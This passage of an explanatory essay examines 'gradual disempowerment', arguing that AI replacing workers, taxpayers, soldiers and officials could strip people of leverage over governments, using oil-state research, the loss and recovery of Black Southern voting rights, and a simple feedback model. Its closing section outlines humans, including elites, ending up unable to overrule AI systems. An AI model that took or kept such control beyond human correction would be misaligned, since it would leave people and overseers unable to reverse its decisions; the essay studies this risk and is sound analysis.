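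Miller's study is good evidence that political voice changes what governments do, but the women who gained the vote also had leverage, because the country depended on their work in factories, schools and homes. The study therefore does not show how much influence a vote gives people whom the state and the economy no longer need.

### Acting for people who cannot vote

Working children could not vote and had little leverage, but adults eventually acted for them. The 1900 US census counted about 1.75 million workers aged 10 to 15, nearly one in five children of that age. Reformers founded the National Child Labor Committee in 1904 and hired Lewis Hine to photograph children in mills and mines. Trade unions joined the campaign partly because cheap child workers held down adult wages.

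Congress banned goods made with child labour from interstate trade in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck the law down two years later. In 1922 it struck down a second law, which taxed employers of children. Congress did not pass a lasting law until 1938, 34 years after the National Child Labor Committee began its work.

By then far fewer children worked. Carolyn Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, found that state minimum-age laws contributed little to the decline between 1880 and 1910. Rising family incomes and machines that did children's jobs may have mattered more. The adults who campaigned for children were therefore asking employers to give up labor that was becoming less valuable to them. By contrast, companies asked to keep people in charge of AI might find it more expensive every year.

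If humanity as a whole lost its influence, no other group of people could campaign on its behalf. The nearest equivalents would be the few people who still had power, countries where citizens had kept their influence, and AI systems. The powerful few might gain from everyone else's weakness. Those countries could apply pressure, as members of the ozone treaty did through trade sanctions, but only while they were strong enough. AI systems might defend people's interests if developers had trained them to, but nobody could then make them continue.

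Reformers could free children from factory work without giving them any power, because the harm was the work. In gradual disempowerment the harm is the loss of power, so an advocate could win people food, homes and medical care, but the harm would remain until they regained control.

### How AI could remove leverage

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken people's hold on the state from several directions at once:

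1. States need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run government offices. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that this need gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights.
2. As AI replaces workers, strikes and unions lose their force. A harmful industry that people would refuse to work for can also run on AI labour.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from people's wages, so they lose less money when people are poor or badly educated.
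4. AI takes over much of policing, surveillance and fighting. Governments depend less on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order, and they can predict and stop protests before these grow.
5. AI takes over administration. Leaders no longer need officials who might object on grounds of conscience or build up power of their own.
6. Elections continue, but governments pay a lower price for ignoring voters or withdrawing their rights.

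Dictatorships have depended on people too. Under authoritarian rule, South Korea and Taiwan invested in schooling because they needed educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this helped turn both into democracies within about two generations. Soldiers can also bring down a regime by refusing orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but the elite troops they were counting on refused to attack. An army of machines that followed every order would have carried out the assault.

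The last step does not follow from the loss of tax revenue alone. A politician who ignores voters can lose the next election even if those voters pay no tax. Whether a defeated government has to leave office matters more, and that depends on officials who count the votes honestly, judges who uphold the result and soldiers who won't help the loser stay. Replacing those people would therefore be more dangerous for democracy than replacing taxpayers, unless the systems that took over followed the constitution rather than whoever held office.

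Paying everyone an allowance out of taxes on AI companies would make people more dependent on the state, a concern Kulveit raised with Davidson. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state could then pressure citizens by threatening to reduce their payments.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to companies and other large organisations as well as states. They argue that powerful actors treat ordinary people well because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A technology company gives its programmers free meals and does their laundry because it needs them and a competitor might hire them. Once AI can do almost any job more cheaply, the company no longer has that reason to treat them well.

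This also affects jobs that people would prefer a human to do. Parents may always want human teachers for their children. But Drago and Laine argue that governments have no economic reason to pay for schools if they no longer gain from an educated workforce. Parents who have lost their incomes cannot pay for schools either.

They name the idea after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil for two reasons. Advanced AI could replace the people that a country living on oil still needs to run its army and offices. It also would not run out, whereas such a country has to prepare for the day when its oil does.

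A government that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens could also fall behind a rival that spent the same money on AI. *The Intelligence Curse* compares bronze and iron weapons to illustrate how technology can change whom rulers need. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it and dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

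Drago and Laine accept that cultures, governments and institutions can resist incentives for a long time. As a warning sign, they suggest a rise in the share of public revenue that comes from AI companies and the firms that rely on them. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By comparison, oil provides about 30% of public revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. The revenue share reveals little by itself, however, since Norway's citizens have far more political power than a simple account of incentives would predict.

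### Evidence from oil states

Political scientists call a state that gets most of its revenue from oil or similar sources a rentier state. These states are the best available test of whether governments listen less to their people when they need less money from them.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted how democratic it was five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country already was. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

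The estimated damage to democracy was greatest in poor countries. In Ross's example, a country of 20 million people begins to export $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income per person was $800 at the start, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. He saw no antidemocratic effect in rich democracies such as Norway, Britain and the United States.

Exports of food and other farm products did not have the same effect as oil. This fits the argument about leverage, because farming employs many more people per dollar of exports, and most of the money goes to private producers rather than the government.

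The evidence on taxation is weaker. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes became more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when Ross looked two or three years ahead. Oil income was also associated with higher military spending, so some governments may have used the money to suppress demands for democracy.

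Haber and Menaldo (2011) raised a serious challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, arguing that oil states might differ from other countries in lasting ways that earlier studies had missed. For example, weak institutions might keep a country from both developing other industries and becoming a democracy, which would make its reliance on oil look like the cause of its dictatorship.

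To avoid this problem, they compared each country with itself over time, using records going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or mineral wealth to make countries less democratic. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, only eight fitted the expected pattern. The relationship ran the other way in 19 and was unclear in the remaining 26. Ross had already reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that removed lasting differences between countries.

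Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries, so oil could hardly make governments independent of their citizens. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

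Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980 in their analysis and found that oil had held back democracy since then. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without substantial oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without substantial oil production did so more than twice as often as countries with it.

They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for studying oil states without comparing them with other countries. After the 1970s, other countries moved further and faster towards democracy than oil states did. Many oil states also became more democratic, which looks like evidence against a curse when those states are studied alone.

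| | Ross | Haber and Menaldo | Andersen and Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1971–1997 | 1800–2006 | 1800–2006 |
| Main comparison | Countries with one another | Each country with itself over time | Each country with itself, with a break around 1980 |
| Finding | Oil goes with less democracy | No general effect | No strong evidence of harm before the 1970s, clear harm since about 1980 |
| Main weakness | Lasting differences between countries could explain the result | Most of the period came before governments controlled the oil money | The cause of the break is not proven |

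Andersen and Ross have the more convincing explanation, because it accounts for both earlier results and fits what is known about who received the money. But they admit they cannot prove that government takeovers caused the change, and Ross was partly defending his own earlier conclusion. The effect they found is also modest. A large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 4.7 points out of 100 with a break in 1984, and by only one point with a break in 1980.

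Andersen and Ross cite other studies which found that oil income helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. By analogy, AI revenue would be more likely to keep existing dictators in power than to turn democracies into dictatorships.

That is only partly reassuring, because oil replaces one thing a government needs from its people and AI could replace many. Before 1979, Iran's government lived on oil and used much of its oil wealth to build up its army, but it could not survive without the workers who pumped the oil and the soldiers who guarded it. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike, and production fell from about six million barrels a day to less than a third of that. The following February the army declared itself neutral and the government fell.

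### Norway and the order of events

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, more than sixty years after it became an independent and stable democracy. By then it also had capable officials, working courts, little corruption and a press that scrutinized the government. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised Norway's finance ministry, doubts that countries at a different stage of development could easily copy this.

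Norway is not the only exception. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Botswana suggests that having democracy before resource wealth can matter even in a poor country. It was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became an independent democracy in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. It has held regular elections since, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost and gave up power peacefully.

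Like Norway before it found oil, today's democracies already have elections and courts, and AI does not yet provide much of their revenue. They could decide in advance who will own that revenue and who will control how the government spends it. Norway created its oil fund only in 1990, two decades after the discovery, so a country does not need every arrangement ready at the start. But Drago and Laine note that 2024 was the 19th consecutive year in which global freedom declined. A country whose institutions are already weakening may no longer resemble Norway when the AI revenue arrives.

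Norway has also continued to depend on its people. If oil provides about 30% of public revenue, the other 70% comes from elsewhere, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, hospitals and army. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large income that its citizens did not earn, but weaker evidence that it can survive when it needs almost nothing from them.

People can be treated well without having political influence. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in childhood fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, deaths in infancy fell only from 263 to 109. Yet Omanis did not gain control of their government. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in states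 like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine expect that fear to fade if AI lets rulers detect almost every threat.

### Whether votes could be enough

Retired people are the best counterexample to the claim that governments listen only to people they need. They no longer work, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. In 2005 President George W. Bush tried to move part of Social Security, the US public pension system, into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but the plan was so unpopular that neither house voted on it.

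But retired people live in societies where most other adults still have leverage. Workers support state pensions partly because they expect to receive them one day, and many would otherwise have to support their own parents. If nearly everyone depended on payments from the state, no large group of workers would have a similar reason to defend them. The example shows that a minority without leverage can do well, but the sceptics need to show that nearly everyone could do well without it.

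A large majority could also legislate to keep people in control, much as Greenblatt expects informed people to vote to change course. This would not require strikes, but the majority would have to stay united against well-funded opponents long enough to win several elections and defend the law in court.

Evidence on how well governments follow majorities is discouraging but disputed. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy questions and found that the views of average Americans had almost no independent effect after accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary voters have less influence to lose to AI than the forecast assumes, but the case for relying on votes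 alone is also weaker.

Davidson answers that people would still own the wealth that AI created and governments could tax it. When Wiblin raised a similar point in their interview, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Duvenaud does not claim to have a decisive argument that people would lose their share, but he thinks they would be very vulnerable if they owned a vast machine economy that they neither ran nor understood.

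The aristocracy is a partly awkward example for him because some of its later losses came from taxes on inherited wealth and land, which British governments raised as more men gained the vote. That suggests a broad electorate can take money from rich owners. But those voters also worked in the mines and factories and served in the army, so their case is no better than that of American women for separating the effect of votes from the effect of leverage.

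Duvenaud expects state payments to make politics more bitter. When people earn their own living, one person's success takes little from others, but if everyone lives on shares of a fixed sum, each group gains by arguing that another deserves less. He accepts that groups could also campaign together for a larger total.

He also expects many people to have more time for politics. He argues that governments can tolerate protests today partly because most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of adults had nothing else to do and AI helped them organise, they could make a country ungovernable, and the government might restrict their freedom in response. Wiblin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose political power because they had become such effective activists. The tension is smaller if voice is separate from leverage, because people could become better at making demands just as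 the state lost its economic reasons to let them move and organise freely. But a government that fears its citizens still has to take account of them, and it might make concessions instead.

### AI in deliberation and persuasion

AI could strengthen political voice directly by helping citizens agree on what they want. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system built at Google DeepMind with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. In small groups, each member wrote an opinion on divisive political questions. One AI model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the most support overall, the members criticised it, and the system revised it.

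Participants preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together, and the successful statements took account of minority views instead of just repeating the majority view. Results were similar in a group chosen to represent the British population.

A preference of 56% is a modest advantage, and most of the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. A system like this could still be useful because it could work with thousands of small groups at once, which would be very expensive with human mediators. But no official had to act on the groups' conclusions, and nobody with money at stake was trying to influence them. The experiment is evidence that AI can help people form a common demand, but it did not test whether a government would respond to one.

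The same technology can also change what people want. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. The donations are stronger evidence than survey answers because people gave something up. Still, giving to a charity after one conversation is easier than changing a long-held political belief, and in an election voters would also hear from the other side.

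Persuasive AI need not weaken people's political voice. A tenants' group that could never afford professional campaigners might use it to win support against a rich landlord. But differences in the quality of AI systems would matter, as they would for AI delegates. A side with much better systems could win over a majority without removing anyone's right to vote, and the election result would look like a free choice.

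Access to the best AI systems matters as much as what they can do. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens use AI that could organise an effective protest or a coup, and expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves. Drago and Laine welcome tools that help people coordinate, but expect AI to replace workers before those tools are good enough or institutions are ready to use them. Governments could reduce that risk by testing such tools now on decisions they must then follow, while they still depend on the people taking part.

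## When the harm weakens the means of correction

Leaded petrol damaged children's brains, but it did not stop their parents from voting or suing, and it did not weaken the courts and legislatures that eventually restricted it. Gradual disempowerment would be different, because the influence people would lose includes the power to vote, sue and strike effectively. The central worry is that each loss would leave people less able to reverse it, which would make further losses more likely.

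A harm can be permanent without weakening the means of correction. An extinct species cannot return, but its extinction leaves people as able as before to protect other species. Some harms that societies corrected did hinder correction to a degree. Nicotine made it harder to quit smoking, and cigarette sales paid for the industry's lobbying. But smokers could still vote, and in 1988 Californians voted to raise the cigarette tax.

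### A simple model

Two equations show why this difference matters. They are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in them. Let h be the share of their original influence that people have lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Let g be the share they would lose each year if nobody responded, and c the strength of the response. For an ordinary harm such as lead, h would stand for damage to health, and the yearly change in h would be:

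dh/dt = g − ch

The response, ch, grows with the harm because people do more about a bigger problem. Suppose g is 0.06 and c is 0.4. When h is 0.10, the harm adds six percentage points a year and the response removes four, so h keeps rising. When h reaches 0.15, the response also removes six points, and the harm settles there.

Now suppose that people need influence in order to respond. They still have 1 − h of it, so the equation becomes:

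dh/dt = g − ch(1 − h)

The response is now weak both when people have lost little influence, because they have little reason to act, and when they have lost nearly all of it, because they have little power to act. It is strongest when they have lost half their influence, and even then it restores only ten percentage points a year (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10). The table compares the two equations.

| Yearly loss (g) | When people respond | Ordinary harm | Harm that weakens the response |
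|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | From the start | Settles at 0.15 | Settles near 0.18 |
| 0.12 | From the start | Settles at 0.30 | Never settles; everything is lost after about 26 years |
| 0.06 | After 13 years, at 0.78 | Below half within two years, then settles at 0.15 | Below half after about 11 years, then settles near 0.18 |
| 0.06 | After 14 years, at 0.84 | Falls back and settles at 0.15 | Keeps rising; everything is lost about seven years later |

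In the second equation, with g at 0.06, the point of no return is about 0.82, or an 82% loss of influence. People who have lost 84% of their influence still have 16%, but they can no longer use it fast enough to stop the decline.

In the first row, where people respond promptly to a slow loss, the two harms settle at almost the same level. A society that was containing the loss could not easily tell which kind it faced, so it should not read too much into early success.

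In the second row, the danger is that people might wrongly conclude that they had nearly solved the problem. At first they lose 12 points of influence a year. By the time half is gone, their response has cut this to two points a year, but it is at its peak and weakens from then on. Their influence stays between 40% and 60% for about nine years.

### Which assumptions matter most

The result depends most on the assumption that the response fades to nothing as people lose influence. Some protections might last longer. Inspectors visit American coal mines whether or not miners are on strike, and people outside the affected society might help. Suppose that lasting institutions and outside help add a fixed amount, s, to the influence people have left, so that the response becomes ch(1 − h + s). With g at 0.06, there is no point of no return if s is greater than 0.15, because the response would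 restore more than six points a year even after people had lost all their influence.

The strength of the response might also increase. If c doubled to 0.8, the faster loss in the table would settle near 0.18 instead of continuing to the end. Davidson expects something like this, because he thinks people will understand the problem much better once it has begun.

The yearly loss might not stay constant either. It would fall if AI stopped replacing people after taking the tasks that were cheapest to hand over. If it fell to zero, people could recover from any loss short of a total one. But a remedy for one loss can cause another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that regulates culture to protect people from harmful AI content. The government gains power over how citizens understand the world, so citizens have a harder time holding the government to account.

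The 14-year delay means little in itself because it comes from invented numbers, but it is within the range of past delays. For the four corrected harms, a serious rule came four to 20 years after there was good evidence. The assumption that people respond in proportion to the harm may also be optimistic, since they might not notice a loss of influence that arrives with better services.

Finally, the model treats society as a single person with one store of influence and one interest in keeping it. In practice, some people may gain from what others lose, as happened in the American South.

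### How Black Southerners lost the vote

After the American Civil War, constitutional amendments and the Union army secured the vote for Black men in the South. In 1876, about three quarters of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and South Carolina, according to *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012). In 1868, 74 of South Carolina's 128 legislators were Black. The governments these voters elected taxed property to pay for public schools.

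Union troops gradually left during the 1870s, and by 1877 white Democrats had used violence and intimidation to take control of all 11 states of the former Confederacy. Black Southerners still had some influence. Federal officials kept prosecuting people who interfered with their votes, and Black politicians continued to win some seats in Congress. *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (Gray and Jenkins, 2024) shows that Southern turnout in presidential elections stayed above 60% through 1888.

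This partial protection ended when support from outside the South failed. Southern senators used a filibuster to defeat a bill that would have strengthened federal supervision of elections, and in 1894 Congress repealed the existing enforcement laws. Beginning with Mississippi in 1890, every former Confederate state adopted poll taxes, literacy tests or similar barriers. Southern turnout fell below 45% by 1900 and averaged less than 26% between 1904 and 1948. For about fifty years, fewer than one in ten Black Southerners were registered to vote.

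Naidu estimated the laws' effects by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. These counties had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but one state often restricted voting before the other. He found that a poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8% to 22%. The number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10% to 23%, with no significant change in white schools. Farmland rose in value by 3.5% even though the Black population fell by 4%. He calculated that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their yearly income, while landowners gained 12%.

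The political scientist V. O. Key argued that the laws mostly formalised an exclusion that violence and poverty had already achieved. Naidu's results are evidence against this, because turnout fell further where the laws applied. He cannot rule out that states passed other harmful laws at the same time, but the smaller electorate would have caused some of those.

Losing the vote then made it harder for Black Southerners to win it back. Local white registrars ran the literacy tests. They answered only to white voters and could fail anyone they liked. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) describes a 1958 hearing in Alabama at which 33 Black citizens, six of them with doctorates, complained that they had been unable to register. One-party rule also gave Southern Democrats secure seats in Congress, where they could block federal action. When the Supreme Court struck down a method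 of excluding Black voters, as it did in 1915 and 1944, states made their literacy tests harder.

These events resemble the behavior of the second equation when outside help is removed. While federal enforcement lasted, Black political influence was lower than in the early 1870s but did not disappear. After enforcement ended, that influence collapsed, and the remaining voters had little reason to restore it. The resemblance is loose because many other things changed in the 1890s, including the rise of a Populist party that made the Black vote more threatening to the Democratic leadership.

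### What made the reversal possible

Black Southerners still had some leverage, because landowners needed their labour. They could move, and some chose where to live by the quality of the schools. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that cutting Black schools further would drive away the best workers and cause a labour problem. Fear of losing workers therefore protected some schooling, but it did not restore the vote. Southern states passed laws to make it harder for workers to leave.

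Migration also eventually increased political support for civil rights. Between 1940 and 1970, over four million Black Americans left the South for northern and western states, where they could vote. Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini (2023), in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences*, found that their arrival increased the Democratic vote and helped elect legislators who more strongly supported civil rights. Some of the added support came from white progressives and working-class voters. Calderon and colleagues suggest that northern newspapers' reports of lynchings may have contributed by making conditions in the South harder to ignore.

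Those who stayed also used the leverage they had. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black passengers were most of the bus company's customers, and from December 1955 they boycotted its buses for more than a year. The boycott hurt the company, but a federal court ruling ended segregation on the buses. In March 1965 television viewers across the country saw police beat peaceful marchers at Selma. President Johnson then asked Congress for a voting rights law and signed it five months later.

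The Voting Rights Act took power from the officials who had abused it. The act banned the South's literacy tests and allowed the president to send federal examiners to register voters directly. It also required many Southern states to get federal approval before changing their election rules, so that they could not replace one barrier with another.

Black voter registration rose quickly after the Voting Rights Act. In the Southern states that had used literacy tests, it went from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968. Mississippi's rate had been under 8% just before the Act, according to NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), and by 1967 the rate was above 50% in every Southern state.

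After the Voting Rights Act, states sent more money to counties where many Black people had gained the vote. Cascio and Washington compared counties with large and small Black populations, both in states where the Act ended literacy tests and in Southern states that had never had them. The average county in the states that lost their tests received 12.4% more state money per person than it otherwise would have, mostly for schools. Few Black politicians held state office at the time, so the change came largely from white politicians who now wanted Black votes. Governor George Wallace of Alabama, who had promised "segregation forever" in 1963, said at his 1971 inauguration that the state belonged to Black and white people alike.

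The reversal shows that people can regain influence even after losing almost all of their vote, though they may depend heavily on outsiders to do so. Black Southerners supplied the marchers, the boycotts and many of the legal challenges, but they needed Congress, federal courts and voters in other states to change the rules. The Act came 75 years after Mississippi's restrictions. By the 1960s machines were replacing many cotton pickers, so Black Southerners' leverage as farm workers was shrinking just as they won. This is some encouragement to people who fear losing their economic value, if they have powerful allies elsewhere.

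The correction can also weaken later. In April 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana map with a second majority-Black district and made it harder to challenge electoral maps as racially discriminatory. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling* counts this as the third time in 13 years that the court has narrowed the Act. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reports that the decision "all but guts" the law, whereas the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) says the court stopped short of that. The ruling reduced what minority voters can do when a state draws districts that dilute their votes, though it did not bring back literacy tests.

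It helped Black Southerners that their employers still needed them and that the rest of the country could still vote. Both might be missing if AI replaced people everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruelest political systems of the past relied on people to run them, which left those people some influence and limited how long such systems could last. Kulveit and colleagues also expect disempowerment to be global, which would leave no society outside it.

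### Whether the forecast leaves out resistance

Jedlička's first reply is that AI will not spread uniformly. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour markets and political traditions, so he expects their paths to diverge. If he is right, a country that kept people in charge could help one that had not, much as northern states helped the South. Competition between countries makes such help less likely, since a careful country might fall behind and lose the power to help. But the outside help in the model need not be large, and disempowerment is less dangerous if it proceeds at different speeds in different countries than if it arrives everywhere at once.

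He also objects that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, like a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contains only reinforcing feedback. He thinks both scenarios treat people as onlookers, although people who see a threat to their freedom usually try to defend it.

Jedlička also thinks that people may act before the harm arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about advanced AI change society so much that they redirect AI's development. People who believed a forecast of disempowerment would then organise against it, and could prevent it.

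The second equation already includes a response that counteracts the loss, so Jedlička's objection does not apply to the model in the way it applies to the scenarios. His argument could still change the result, because resistance while people still had nearly all their influence to resist with would either strengthen the response or reduce the yearly loss. But that resistance would have to be strong enough and aimed at the right thing.

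Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than his conclusion. The Luddites broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He acknowledges that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Machines spread through both industries despite the revolts.

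Jedlička also describes how resistance could make matters worse. If a government suppressed an uprising, the existing order might grow stronger and delay change for decades or prevent it permanently. People whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a bloc to defend them, creating another reinforcing feedback. He warns against judging the odds only from societies that survived. Societies have often corrected their course, he writes, but nothing guarantees that they would do so when facing AI more intelligent than they are.

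Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect AI surveillance and policing to prevent it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. If people resist while governments still need human police and soldiers, Jedlička's view is more plausible. If they wait until AI has taken over most of that work, Kulveit and colleagues probably have the stronger argument. Jedlička makes a good case that the process would not be smooth, but people can resist a harm for a long time without correcting it, as Black Southerners did for decades before they reversed their disenfranchisement.

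### Evidence that people are responding

Public concern about AI is widespread and has grown. In 2021, 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By 2025, 50% were more concerned and only 10% were more excited, according to the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. In the exit poll from the November 2026 elections, two thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good.

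These answers make it hard to see the public as passive. They are weaker evidence that people would resist losing influence in particular, since someone may worry about AI because of electricity bills, cheating at school or chatbots that harm children. A person can also want stricter rules for AI and still let it make more and more of her decisions.

Far fewer people have protested against AI than worry about it. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes outside AI companies and attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. He accepts that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading but thinks they could grow, partly because many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may organise better than those at risk in the past.

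The most successful protest was a 2023 strike by about 11,500 American film and television writers, which lasted nearly five months and had AI among its main concerns. Under their new contract, studios could not require writers to use AI or treat text produced by AI as a writer's work when deciding pay and credit. This protected human influence directly by letting writers decide when to use AI. But studios agreed to it because they still needed the writers.

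State laws are the clearest sign that democratic institutions can respond while people still have most of their influence. The table covers five laws from California, New York and Illinois that were in force in 2026 or due to take effect by January 2027.

| Law | Main requirement | Effect on human influence |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on the most advanced AI | The largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Indirect: outsiders learn more about what companies do |
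| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents | Indirect, for the same reason |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Employers avoid discriminatory uses and tell workers when they use AI | Little: workers get fairer treatment but no say over whether to use AI |
| Illinois law on AI in therapy | Licensed professionals make the decisions about treatment | Direct, in one profession |
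| Illinois law on community colleges | A qualified person teaches each course | Direct, in one kind of college |

The California and New York laws mainly address disasters. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Gradual disempowerment doesn't happen in a single incident, so a developer could contribute to it for years without having anything to report. Still, a later law could build on these two, since California's protects employees who reveal serious dangers and both give officials experience in supervising AI companies.

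The two narrow Illinois laws do more for human influence, although legislators passed them mainly to protect patients and students. They reserve certain work for people, however capable AI becomes. That also preserves some of the workers' leverage, since a college that must employ teachers has to take their demands seriously. But the laws cover a tiny part of the economy, and a future legislature could repeal them if AI therapists or teachers became cheaper and better.

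In 2025 California's legislature passed a broader protection, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have kept a person responsible for some decisions about the workers who remained, but it would not have prevented employers from replacing staff with AI.

None of the five laws protects human influence across the economy or the state. They are good evidence that legislators can act early on AI, but they mostly address harms that have identifiable victims or cause sudden damage. In the model's terms, the response to AI in general is already fairly strong, but the response to disempowerment has barely begun.

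### Who would hold the lost influence

If people respond early enough, they may contain their loss of influence before it becomes irreversible. AI could still make many decisions, but citizens would need enough influence to take those decisions back when they wanted to. Lawmakers would have to protect that ability before most people felt they had lost anything. The experience of the 1890s suggests that the outside institutions that enforce people's rights also need protection, because their failure allowed people's remaining influence to collapse.

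Power concentration would be a different outcome. When Black citizens in the South lost the vote, landowners gained influence and used some of it to keep the arrangement in place. Similarly, a few people who controlled powerful AI might see everyone else's loss as their gain. Total human influence might hardly fall, so a single value of h would not show the problem.

Such an outcome could last a long time, but humans would still be in charge, and they might quarrel, die or need support from those they had excluded, as white politicians in the South needed Black votes after 1965. Another country might also put pressure on them. AI could make their rule more durable than the landowners' by replacing the workers and soldiers they would otherwise depend on.

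If everyone lost influence to AI systems or to institutions that no longer needed people, no human group would have an interest in preserving the result. Davidson sees this as a reason for optimism, because everyone would want to fix it. But under the second equation, people beyond the threshold also want to fix it and fail because they no longer have enough influence. Power concentration could also lead to this outcome, if the few in charge handed so much to AI that they could no longer overrule it. People excluded by a human elite could try to win over some of its members, but if the elite had lost control too, they could appeal only to the AI systems.
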